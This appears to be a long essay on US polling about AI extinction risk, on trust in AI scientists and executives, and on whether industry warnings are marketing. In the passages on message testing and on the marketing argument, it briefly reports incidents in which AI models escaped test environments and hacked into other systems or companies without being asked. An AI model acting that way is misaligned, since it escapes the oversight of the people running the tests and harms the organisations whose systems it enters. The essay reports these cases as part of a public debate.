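Changes in opinion over time cannot explain most of this range. *The Argument*'s two figures, one about probability and the other about salience, come from the same people in the same week. Rethink Priorities' figures also come from a single survey, in which more than twice as many people thought extinction likely when the question covered a longer period. If a question sets no time limit, people can consider the whole future of the species, which should raise the number again.

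The Quinnipiac question measures concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so even a person who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully agree that this is concerning. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may report how much they worry, while others may report how bad they think extinction would be, and people mostly agree about that.

YouGov's polls from 2023 show how much the wording of a question matters. In August about three quarters of voters in both parties agreed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In November 43% of adults were concerned that AI would end it. A real fall of 30 points in three months is hard to believe. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is almost the same as YouGov's figure from August 2023, when the wording was similar. Comparing it with YouGov's 43% instead would wrongly suggest that fear had risen sharply over three years.

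Wording probably also explains the drop from 53% to 27%, though less clearly, since both questions used the word "likely". Other polls from those eight months give no reason to think that fear halved. "Destroy humanity" may include the collapse of civilization, or people losing what makes them human, whereas extinction means that everyone dies. One poll sampled adults and the other registered voters. Even so, if people held firm beliefs about whether humanity will survive, the change in wording should have affected their answers less.

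Earlier in 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. Because AI is a technology, this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI alone. Yet in September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI. Some of the difference may be a real change over the intervening months, but it seems likely that some comes from the wording of the question, because naming a specific danger brings to mind fears that the general category does not.

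### Do people act on what they tell pollsters?

In *The Argument*'s poll, voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction seem barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, the share was between 5 and 6% (4 points out of 73). The 7% is rough because of rounding, and the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 11%.

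Many of these answers may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Some may be non-attitudes, and others may be expressive, meaning that the respondent uses the question to show dislike of AI or of the companies or politicians behind it. The answers' sensitivity to wording supports this interpretation, and so does the new gap between liberals and conservatives, who have presumably seen much the same evidence about AI.

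People's concern about their own jobs has been steadier than their concern about extinction. In four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, 34 or 35% of American workers were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours. Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction fell by 7 points and rose again. Workers know something about their own jobs, but most people have no similar knowledge about extinction, so their answers may reflect the tone of the news.

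The other reading is that the fear is sincere but people give priority to nearer concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about losing work to self-driving trucks. About AI turning against people, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels that way has little reason to rank AI above wages, even if they take the danger seriously.

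People treat other catastrophes similarly. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Americans seldom vote on nuclear weapons, but few people would conclude that they consider the weapons harmless. When YouGov began its series in April 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

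How important AI looks also depends on the type of question. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many thought the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Respondents could rate every issue highly because they didn't have to choose between them. *The Argument* measured salience, which the AP-NORC poll did not, by making voters choose two issues. AI ranked below nearly everything else.

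People who say they know a great deal about AI also seem more afraid of extinction. In the YouGov poll from late 2024, 49% of them were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. If people were only making up the fear when asked, it should be weakest among those who have thought about the subject. This evidence is limited because respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who exaggerate that may exaggerate other things too. People who use AI regularly, however, seem more optimistic about it. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, although more Americans overall expected harm than good.

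On balance, the general direction of opinion seems sincere, but the exact figures deserve scepticism. Majorities have wanted slower development in polls with different wordings and sampling methods. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People with no opinion would be unlikely to give such consistent answers. But the 27% who consider extinction likely probably haven't weighed the evidence and settled on a probability above one half. Many may mean only that the danger is real and that they don't like where things are going.

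The issue has low salience now, but that could change. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would damage Republicans until it happened in 2022. On this view, fear of AI stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, and then opinion can change quickly. The analogy is reasonable for job losses but works poorly for extinction, because no voters would be left to react. A smaller disaster would have to change opinion first.

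*The Argument*'s 6% figure dates from before the September warnings and may have risen since. By October, AI had become prominent in several major midterm races, but Ortutay and Sanders report that the AI issue in those races was data centres. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area and 21% were in favour.

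## Whom people trust to speak about advanced AI

Most people can't check a prediction about AGI themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it. Psychologists call a speaker's believability source credibility, and usually divide it into competence, which is whether the speaker knows the subject, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker will be honest about it. A customer may think that a mechanic understands brakes but doubt the mechanic's honesty in saying that the car needs new ones.

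### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured the effect of a source by giving students in a Yale history course identical articles with different names at the end. The students first answered an opinion questionnaire and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later they read four short articles on current disputes, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some copies of the submarine article carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others carried the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

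The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of the quiz questions correctly after reading articles with trusted names and 82% after articles with mistrusted ones. But a net 23% of them moved towards the article's view when they read it under a trusted name, compared with 7% under a mistrusted one. The submarine article comes closest to a claim about AGI, because it was about what engineers could build. It also produced the largest difference, with 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On whether television would close cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, but with about 30 students in each group this may have been chance.

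Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted names had fallen to about 12%, while agreement with the mistrusted names had risen to 14%. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers take in an argument whoever makes it, but resist accepting it while they connect it with a source they distrust. After a few weeks, readers still remember the argument but no longer connect it with its source, so they resist it less.

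If this sleeper effect also occurs with AGI, people who dismiss a prediction because it comes from Sam Altman may be more inclined to believe it a month later. But Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources that could plausibly have taken either side. They expected no sleeper effect when a person is so closely tied to a position that thinking of the issue brings the person to mind, and Altman may be that closely tied to AGI. Their main results also come from only 61 students, who read the articles because a visiting lecturer told them to.

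Hovland and Weiss's experiment also cannot separate the effect of competence from that of trustworthiness. Oppenheimer presumably knew more about reactors than the editors of *Pravda*, and the students also had more reason to think him honest. Every article was shown with a source's name, so the researchers could not tell whether credible names had made the articles more persuasive or less credible names had made them less persuasive.

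### Competent but cold

Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, asked adults online how competent and how warm American society considers people in typical jobs. Warmth means seeming to be on the audience's side, which Fiske and Dupree treat as the basis of trust. Scientists, researchers, engineers and chief executives were rated competent but cold, as were lawyers and accountants. Most prominent AGI proponents have at least one of the first four jobs.

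Susan Fiske said of scientists, in a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, "People do believe we have the knowledge." But people doubt scientists' intentions, and many suspect them of wanting more research money, trying to hurt corporations or showing off. The job title seems to matter too. COMPASS, a science communication organization, reports that professors fell into the warmer group, although many professors are scientists. An AI researcher might therefore seem more trustworthy when a newspaper calls them a professor.

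People may find scientists distant without thinking them dishonest, so "cold" may be too simple a description. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, people rated the typical scientist as more competent but less sociable than the typical citizen or novelist. Scientists scored slightly higher than citizens on general moral character, but lower on how much they care about harm and fairness.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

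All this research is about scientists in general. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked Americans about AI scientists in particular. They surveyed different samples from a national probability panel. In November 2023, 1,538 adults rated climate scientists. In February 2024, 1,555 rated both AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,716 did so in February 2025. Each group of scientists was rated on the same 13 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers grouped the statements into five factors: credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. In the table below, a higher score is always more favourable.

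| Statement | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Do not feel superior | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
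| Unbiased in their area | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Overcome bias | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Benefit the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Overall, AI scientists were rated less favorably than both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to ratings of prudence, especially on the statement about unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that statement in both years, and it also showed the largest gap between them and climate scientists.

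Despite the low prudence rating, the public does not seem to think AI scientists are unusually sloppy or arrogant. It rated them nearly as well as scientists in general on cutting corners and feeling superior. But it thinks their work will cause trouble that they didn't plan. Trustworthiness mattered at least as much as consequences, with a gap between AI scientists and scientists in general of 0.59 points for trustworthiness and 0.52 for consequences.

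Agreement with the statement about consequences may also reflect views of the technology more than views of the people who work on it. In *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, the version about science in general reads, "Science creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones." Someone could agree with that about AI while admiring everyone who works on it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about the use of AI in science and technology. Almost 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

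The scores for competence and trustworthiness fit Fiske's account well. Competence was the AI scientists' highest score, at 3.65, while trustworthiness scored 2.97, just below the neutral point of 3. This gap of 0.68 was about twice as large as for scientists in general and three times as large as for climate scientists. Still, the average respondent was neutral about AI scientists' trustworthiness rather than distrustful.

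Walter and colleagues also found that opinions about scientists predicted support for research funding less well for AI than for other fields. Together with political ideology, these opinions explained 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research in 2025, compared with 46% for science in general and 61% for climate science. The best predictor for AI was whether people thought the research was beneficial. Perhaps people's views of AI depend less on their views of its scientists, which would limit how much a more credible speaker could change them.

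In early 2025, views of AI scientists differed little by politics. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Views of AI companies have since become more partisan, with Republicans more favorable. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. A warning from a university and a warning from OpenAI may therefore appeal to different voters.

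### Companies, governments and independent experts

Americans trust independent experts much more than AI companies to make decisions about AI. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out online in November and December 2025. In the survey, 43% trusted independent experts to decide how people develop and use AI, and 15% trusted AI companies. The federal government and international bodies each had the trust of 20%, and state and local government had the trust of 19%.

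Anthropic is one of the companies that respondents were judging, so it had no obvious reason to make the industry look worse than it is. But the result does support Anthropic's proposal for mandatory independent safety testing. The word "independent" also makes experts sound more trustworthy, and respondents might have trusted them less if the question had named a particular professor with a grant from OpenAI. Even with that wording, less than half the public trusted the experts.

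Trust in the companies is also low in other polls. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Two months later, 33% told the Pew Research Center that they had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that this was the lowest share for any group in the survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

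The ranking of groups depends on the question asked. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust to use AI responsibly, the share who trust a group minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, ahead of news organizations at −22 and also ahead of the federal government, which ranked above AI companies in Anthropic's survey. People may think AI companies handle the technology more competently than politicians do but still not want them to make the rules. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores.

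Most people hear about AGI proponents through the news, so the low score for news organizations is a problem for all of them. Politicians are not an obvious alternative. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in October that a majority disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. Slightly more respondents trusted Democrats than Republicans on the issue, but many trusted neither party or weren't sure.

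Independent experts could lose some of their advantage by campaigning. However, *Advocacy*, a study that interviewed 47 climate scientists about their worries, cites evidence that they can argue for policies without losing credibility with the public, at least when the policy is already widely accepted. Most Americans already want AI development to slow down, so a researcher who asks for that may be fairly safe, though demanding a permanent ban would be riskier.

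AGI forecasts often span decades, and *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* treats it as an open question whether admitting such uncertainty makes a speaker more or less credible.

### Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hinton

In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Each executive was distrusted by a majority of respondents (Euronews, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir. The figures were 69% for Altman, 70% for Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

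Gizmodo gives rounded figures: about 75% did not trust Altman, and about 75% did not trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Altman figure is probably wrong, because TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports, as Wilkins does, that 31% trusted him, the second-best result of the nine. The Amodei figure is therefore rough as well, but if it is about right, years of warning about AI have not made him more trusted than the others, at least among young adults.

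The published shares for Nadella and Altman add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they had never heard of someone. A person who doesn't recognize Amodei's name has little reason to choose "trust". Anthropic itself has a better reputation, ranking 15th among the 100 most visible companies in the Axios poll, which covered all ages.

Generation Lab's poll listed only executives, so it has no figure for Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who now warns about AI. A rating of Hinton might not be very informative anyway. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites research in which Americans typically could not name any living scientist, so most people asked about Hinton would probably be reacting to the pollster's description of him.

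Many people may find AI companies hard to tell apart. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,087 adults answered questions aloud. When asked about six AI companies by name, most respondents had little to say because they didn't know enough to distinguish them. They did have opinions about Musk, and their views of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended mostly on what they already thought of him.

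### Distrusting the builders but fearing what they build

Many Americans distrust the people who build AI, yet seem to accept their claim that it is powerful and dangerous. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted AI company leaders, so at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) held both views.

Slingshot Strategies came close to asking about this directly when it quoted Musk's warning that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. The warning made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several said it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it. Others thought his intelligence and track record made him a better choice than most.

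Part of the answer may be that people doubt the builders' motives rather than their knowledge. The scores for AI scientists in Walter and colleagues' study support this, as does Fiske's research on professions. The polls about company leaders do too, because they asked whether people trusted these leaders to decide about AI, use it responsibly or act in the public interest, not whether people believed what the leaders say about it. A respondent could answer "none at all" to Quinnipiac and still think that Altman knows better than almost anyone what the next model will do.

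But suspicion about motives should also make people doubt claims that help a company sell its products, such as the claim that its technology is extremely powerful. People do doubt this to some extent, since the public expects much less of AI by 2030 than Anthropic's staff do. The public seems readier to believe that AI is dangerous, which seems like something a company would rather not admit, though some critics think the warnings are advertising too. People would respond this way if they thought the companies were knowledgeable but self-interested, but they would also do so if they had simply used AI less than Anthropic's staff have.

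People may also believe in the danger for reasons unrelated to the companies. Most of Slingshot's respondents could hardly tell the companies apart, so they probably hadn't taken their worries from any particular chief executive. In Anthropic's survey, the most common fears were about job losses, dependence on AI and misinformation, and people had similar fears about earlier technologies. More people worried about AI being used for crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

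Political message testing suggests the same thing. The consulting firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that the most convincing case for safety rules starts with current problems, such as harm to children, then describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turns to future catastrophes. People have less need to trust a speaker who starts from things they already believe.

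This works less well for extinction, which nobody has experienced. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can make people more aware of existential risks, and that these risks may come more from expert discussion than from actual incidents. If so, people did get the idea of extinction from speakers. But many of those speakers were academics, whom the public trusts more than it trusts companies, so it would not be puzzling if people believed them. The sleeper effect could also play a part, since "AI might kill us all" is easier to remember than who said it.

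The distrust may make the danger more believable. Someone who thinks Zuckerberg is careless or greedy has an extra reason to fear a powerful machine built by Meta. There are signs of this in the polls. Gallup found that among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, and worried less about every harm listed in the survey.

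These are only correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who decides that AI is harmful has a good reason to stop trusting the people who make it. A general dislike of the technology industry would also produce both attitudes. The experiments in *The Immoral Landscape?* do at least show that it is psychologically plausible for distrust of AI's makers to lead people to see AI as harmful. Participants thought that scientists value knowledge and exploration above morality, and considered them potentially more dangerous than ordinary people, but did not dislike them. People could therefore suspect that AI researchers would build something dangerous out of curiosity without hating them.

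Doubt about motives is the best supported of these explanations, because Walter and colleagues measured competence and trustworthiness separately and found a large difference between them. Most of the everyday worry about jobs and misinformation probably has other origins. It is plausible that distrust increases fear, but so far the polls fit the idea that fear increases distrust just as well. If distrust does increase fear, company leaders who try to reassure the public could make people more afraid, because each reassurance would remind them who is in charge.

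## Hype and the suspicion of selling

People discount what a company says about its own products because it has a reason to exaggerate. Some critics of the AI industry think people should distrust its warnings as much as its promises. In their view, a researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is also telling investors how powerful the product is, perhaps without meaning to.

### What counts as hype

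Hype is talk about a technology that goes beyond the evidence and serves to attract attention, money or customers. It doesn't have to be a lie. *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (Intemann, 2022) discusses a newspaper story about a stroke patient who walked again after stem cell treatment. The trial had only 18 patients and tested safety, not effectiveness. The article mentioned both facts, but many readers would still have believed that the treatment was a cure. Intemann counts the story as hype regardless of what the journalist intended.

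Fraud involves deliberate falsehood, as when Theranos made up claims about a machine that could run many medical tests on one drop of blood. Someone who misreads a test result has made an honest error, and will normally correct it when a colleague points it out. An optimist may expect AGI in 2028 and call that a guess, but telling investors that it is certain would be hype, even if the optimist believes it.

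*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype more strictly than Intemann does, as any claim about performance or capabilities without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Most forecasts of AGI would count as hype under this definition, and so would most warnings about it, because nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet. Intemann's definition is more useful here because it recognizes that decision-makers need predictions and that every prediction goes beyond the evidence to some extent.

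Intemann reserves "hype" for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated dangers "alarmism". Whether a warning is alarmist depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that a chemical leaching from plastic cages damaged the eggs of mice. She later warned the public about the same chemical in baby bottles, and the industry called the warning alarmist. The evidence about humans was thin, but Intemann thinks it can be reasonable to demand less evidence when the possible victims are babies. The same reasoning applies to warnings of extinction, but only up to a point, because otherwise it would justify any warning that was frightening enough.

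Claims about AGI are especially hard to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some undefined future date. These promises can attract money for decades because they have no deadline, whereas ordinary hype ends in disappointment when the product arrives. Since the paper was published, some claims about AI have become checkable, including those about mathematics, but the promise of a transformed civilization still can't be checked.

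### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay that Vice cites as *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel complained about critics who exaggerate a technology's power in order to make it look dangerous. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition systems to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But software can't reliably read emotions from faces. A law written for the accurate systems Merkley described would do little for someone whom the real ones misjudge, and his worry makes the product sound as if it works.

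In the autumn of 2026 some writers used "criti-hype" differently. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones is describing insiders who are selling the technology, rather than Vinsel's outside critics who believe the sales talk. In both versions, the word fits only if the technology is weaker than the critic supposes. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype has therefore assumed an answer to the main question of how powerful AI is or soon will be.

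### "Not a marketing stunt"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology may wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt".

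Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, also agreed. Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned.

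The post had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Politicians of both parties called for action. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

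Within days, other writers called the warnings a sales technique. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. The news site Zeteo published an essay from each side. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that tales of rogue AI generate press and impress investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

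Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will most likely die. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Soares helped write, gives the reasons. MIRI expects AI to keep improving past human ability and to pursue goals. If the AI is built with today's methods, MIRI thinks those goals will probably be the wrong ones. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop AI companies, so its warning is hard to see as an advertisement for their products.

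### The marketing argument, step by step

Few critics spell out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To say that AI could kill everyone is to say that it is extremely powerful.
2. Investors pay for power, and frightened governments write rules that favour the largest companies.
3. So AI companies gain from the warnings.
4. Therefore the people who give the warnings don't mean them.

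A product powerful enough to exterminate humanity isn't necessarily one that people want to buy. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". Marks, however, pointed to models that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. A customer who hears about this may well conclude that the model is clever but shouldn't have access to the company's email.

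Investors care more about potential than customers do, so the argument is stronger for them. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Buyers at those prices must expect something extraordinary. Serazio notes that an open letter in 2023 warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. The letter evidently didn't scare investors off, but that doesn't mean it attracted them, because ChatGPT's millions of users are a simpler explanation for the investment.

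The companies' commercials are a better guide to what they think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some, AI organizes a book club or helps to write a child's fan letter. If marketing departments believed that the fear of death sold subscriptions, they would presumably have used it in some television commercials. The companies may use a different pitch for investors.

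Rules can favour large companies because small firms can't afford the lawyers and testing that compliance requires. Altman acknowledged this danger before Congress in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A sceptic may think he did so to disarm suspicion, and the testimony doesn't rule that out. But the proposals of September 2026 were harsher than a licensing scheme. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centres, and Axios described the AI companies as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics. Mild alarm plausibly helped the leading companies in 2023, but it is much less plausible that the stronger alarm of 2026 did.

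Even if the companies did gain, that wouldn't show they were insincere. A roofer profits if a homeowner believes the roof leaks. That is a good reason to get a second opinion, but some roofs do leak, and many roofers who say so are honest. To show that a speaker is insincere, a critic needs evidence about what the speaker thinks, such as private remarks that contradict the public ones. Coxon says the private remarks he heard were more alarmed than the public ones, because executives tone down their public language to sound sensible. Outsiders can't verify his account, but if the warnings were marketing, the private remarks should have been less alarmed.

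The history of the idea also supports the sincerity of the fear. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, traces the extinction argument to Nick Bostrom and notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. People were afraid before they had anything to sell, so it is hard to agree with Ball that the industry imposed the story. Some have also acted on the belief at their own expense. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity probably won't last long enough for him to need the money.

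The critics' best evidence of insincerity is that most of the people who give these warnings keep building AI. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asks whether Thomas and his colleagues will do so when Anthropic's share sale brings in billions. Those who keep building AI usually answer that if they stopped, less careful rivals would get there first. This answer is suspiciously convenient because it lets them fear the technology and still be paid to develop it.

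People often sincerely believe things that are convenient for them. Seymour, in Jacobin, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Suspicion would be more useful if it were directed at the companies' further belief that they, rather than somebody else, should build AI, since that is the convenient belief, not the belief that AI is dangerous.

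The warning could also be true even if the people giving it were insincere, so critics who want to show that AI won't kill everyone have to argue about AI itself. Seymour also does this, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it is a misunderstanding to say that it wants to survive. Bensinger and colleagues would disagree. The incidents Marks described suggest that the word "goals" matters less than Seymour thinks, since a company is unlikely to care whether a model that broke into its systems had goals in the philosophical sense. The companies' share prices have no bearing on this dispute, which is about whether the danger is real.

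### Speaking against one's own interest

Coxon seems to have expected to be accused of marketing. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, and so no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Psychologists have good evidence that such details affect an audience.

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts and prosecutors should have either more power or less. The criminal did not persuade the students when he argued for less, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. So an audience that thinks badly of a speaker may still believe him when he seems to have no selfish reason for what he says.

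In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. Some had learned beforehand that the politician had a background in business or was speaking to a pro-business audience, so they expected a different speech. These participants found the politician less biased and more persuasive than did those who had expected the environmental speech.

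Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. A speaker has a reporting bias if something discourages them from saying what they think, such as an audience they want to please. They have a knowledge bias if their background has given them a distorted picture, so they may be honest and still wrong. Participants tended to judge a politician insincere if he told the audience what it wanted to hear, but not if he merely held the views that his background would suggest.

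Resigning reduces reporting bias, because a former employee no longer has to please the company, but it does nothing about knowledge bias. Coxon had spent three years among colleagues who, by his account, share the fear. People who already worry about AI are also probably more likely than others to apply to Anthropic. When several of these people agree, an outsider can't tell whether they have all seen the same danger or picked up the same opinion.

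These experiments used written messages on ordinary political subjects, and nobody seems to have repeated them with warnings about AGI. If the findings do apply to such warnings, a speaker's credibility depends largely on what the audience thinks the speaker's interest is. An employee who calls their company's product deadly will impress someone who assumes the company wants it to look safe, but will sound like they are selling it to someone who has accepted the marketing argument. That argument can therefore reduce a speaker's credibility even if it is a poor guide to their sincerity.

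This may be why so much of the dispute was about Coxon's employment record. Tenbarge stressed that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months. Coxon said he had worked there for roughly four months. A short stay makes the sacrifice look smaller, although equity in a company worth perhaps $2 trillion is a lot to give up after any length of time. He also gained a huge audience, which has some value.

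### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were serious, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not serious. To update a belief, a listener multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

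Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Evidence | Chance if the danger is serious | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive who is raising money gives a warning | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 6% |
| One particular employee resigns and gives a warning | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4 | 17% |
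| At least one of 3,000 employees does so | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 5.2% |

The chief executive's warning is weak evidence of danger because it would be nearly as likely if there were none. If commercial motives made it exactly as likely either way, the listener should ignore it. It would be evidence of safety only if chief executives warned more often when there was nothing to fear. Critics who treat a self-interested warning as a sign that AI is harmless are assuming this, and it seems unlikely.

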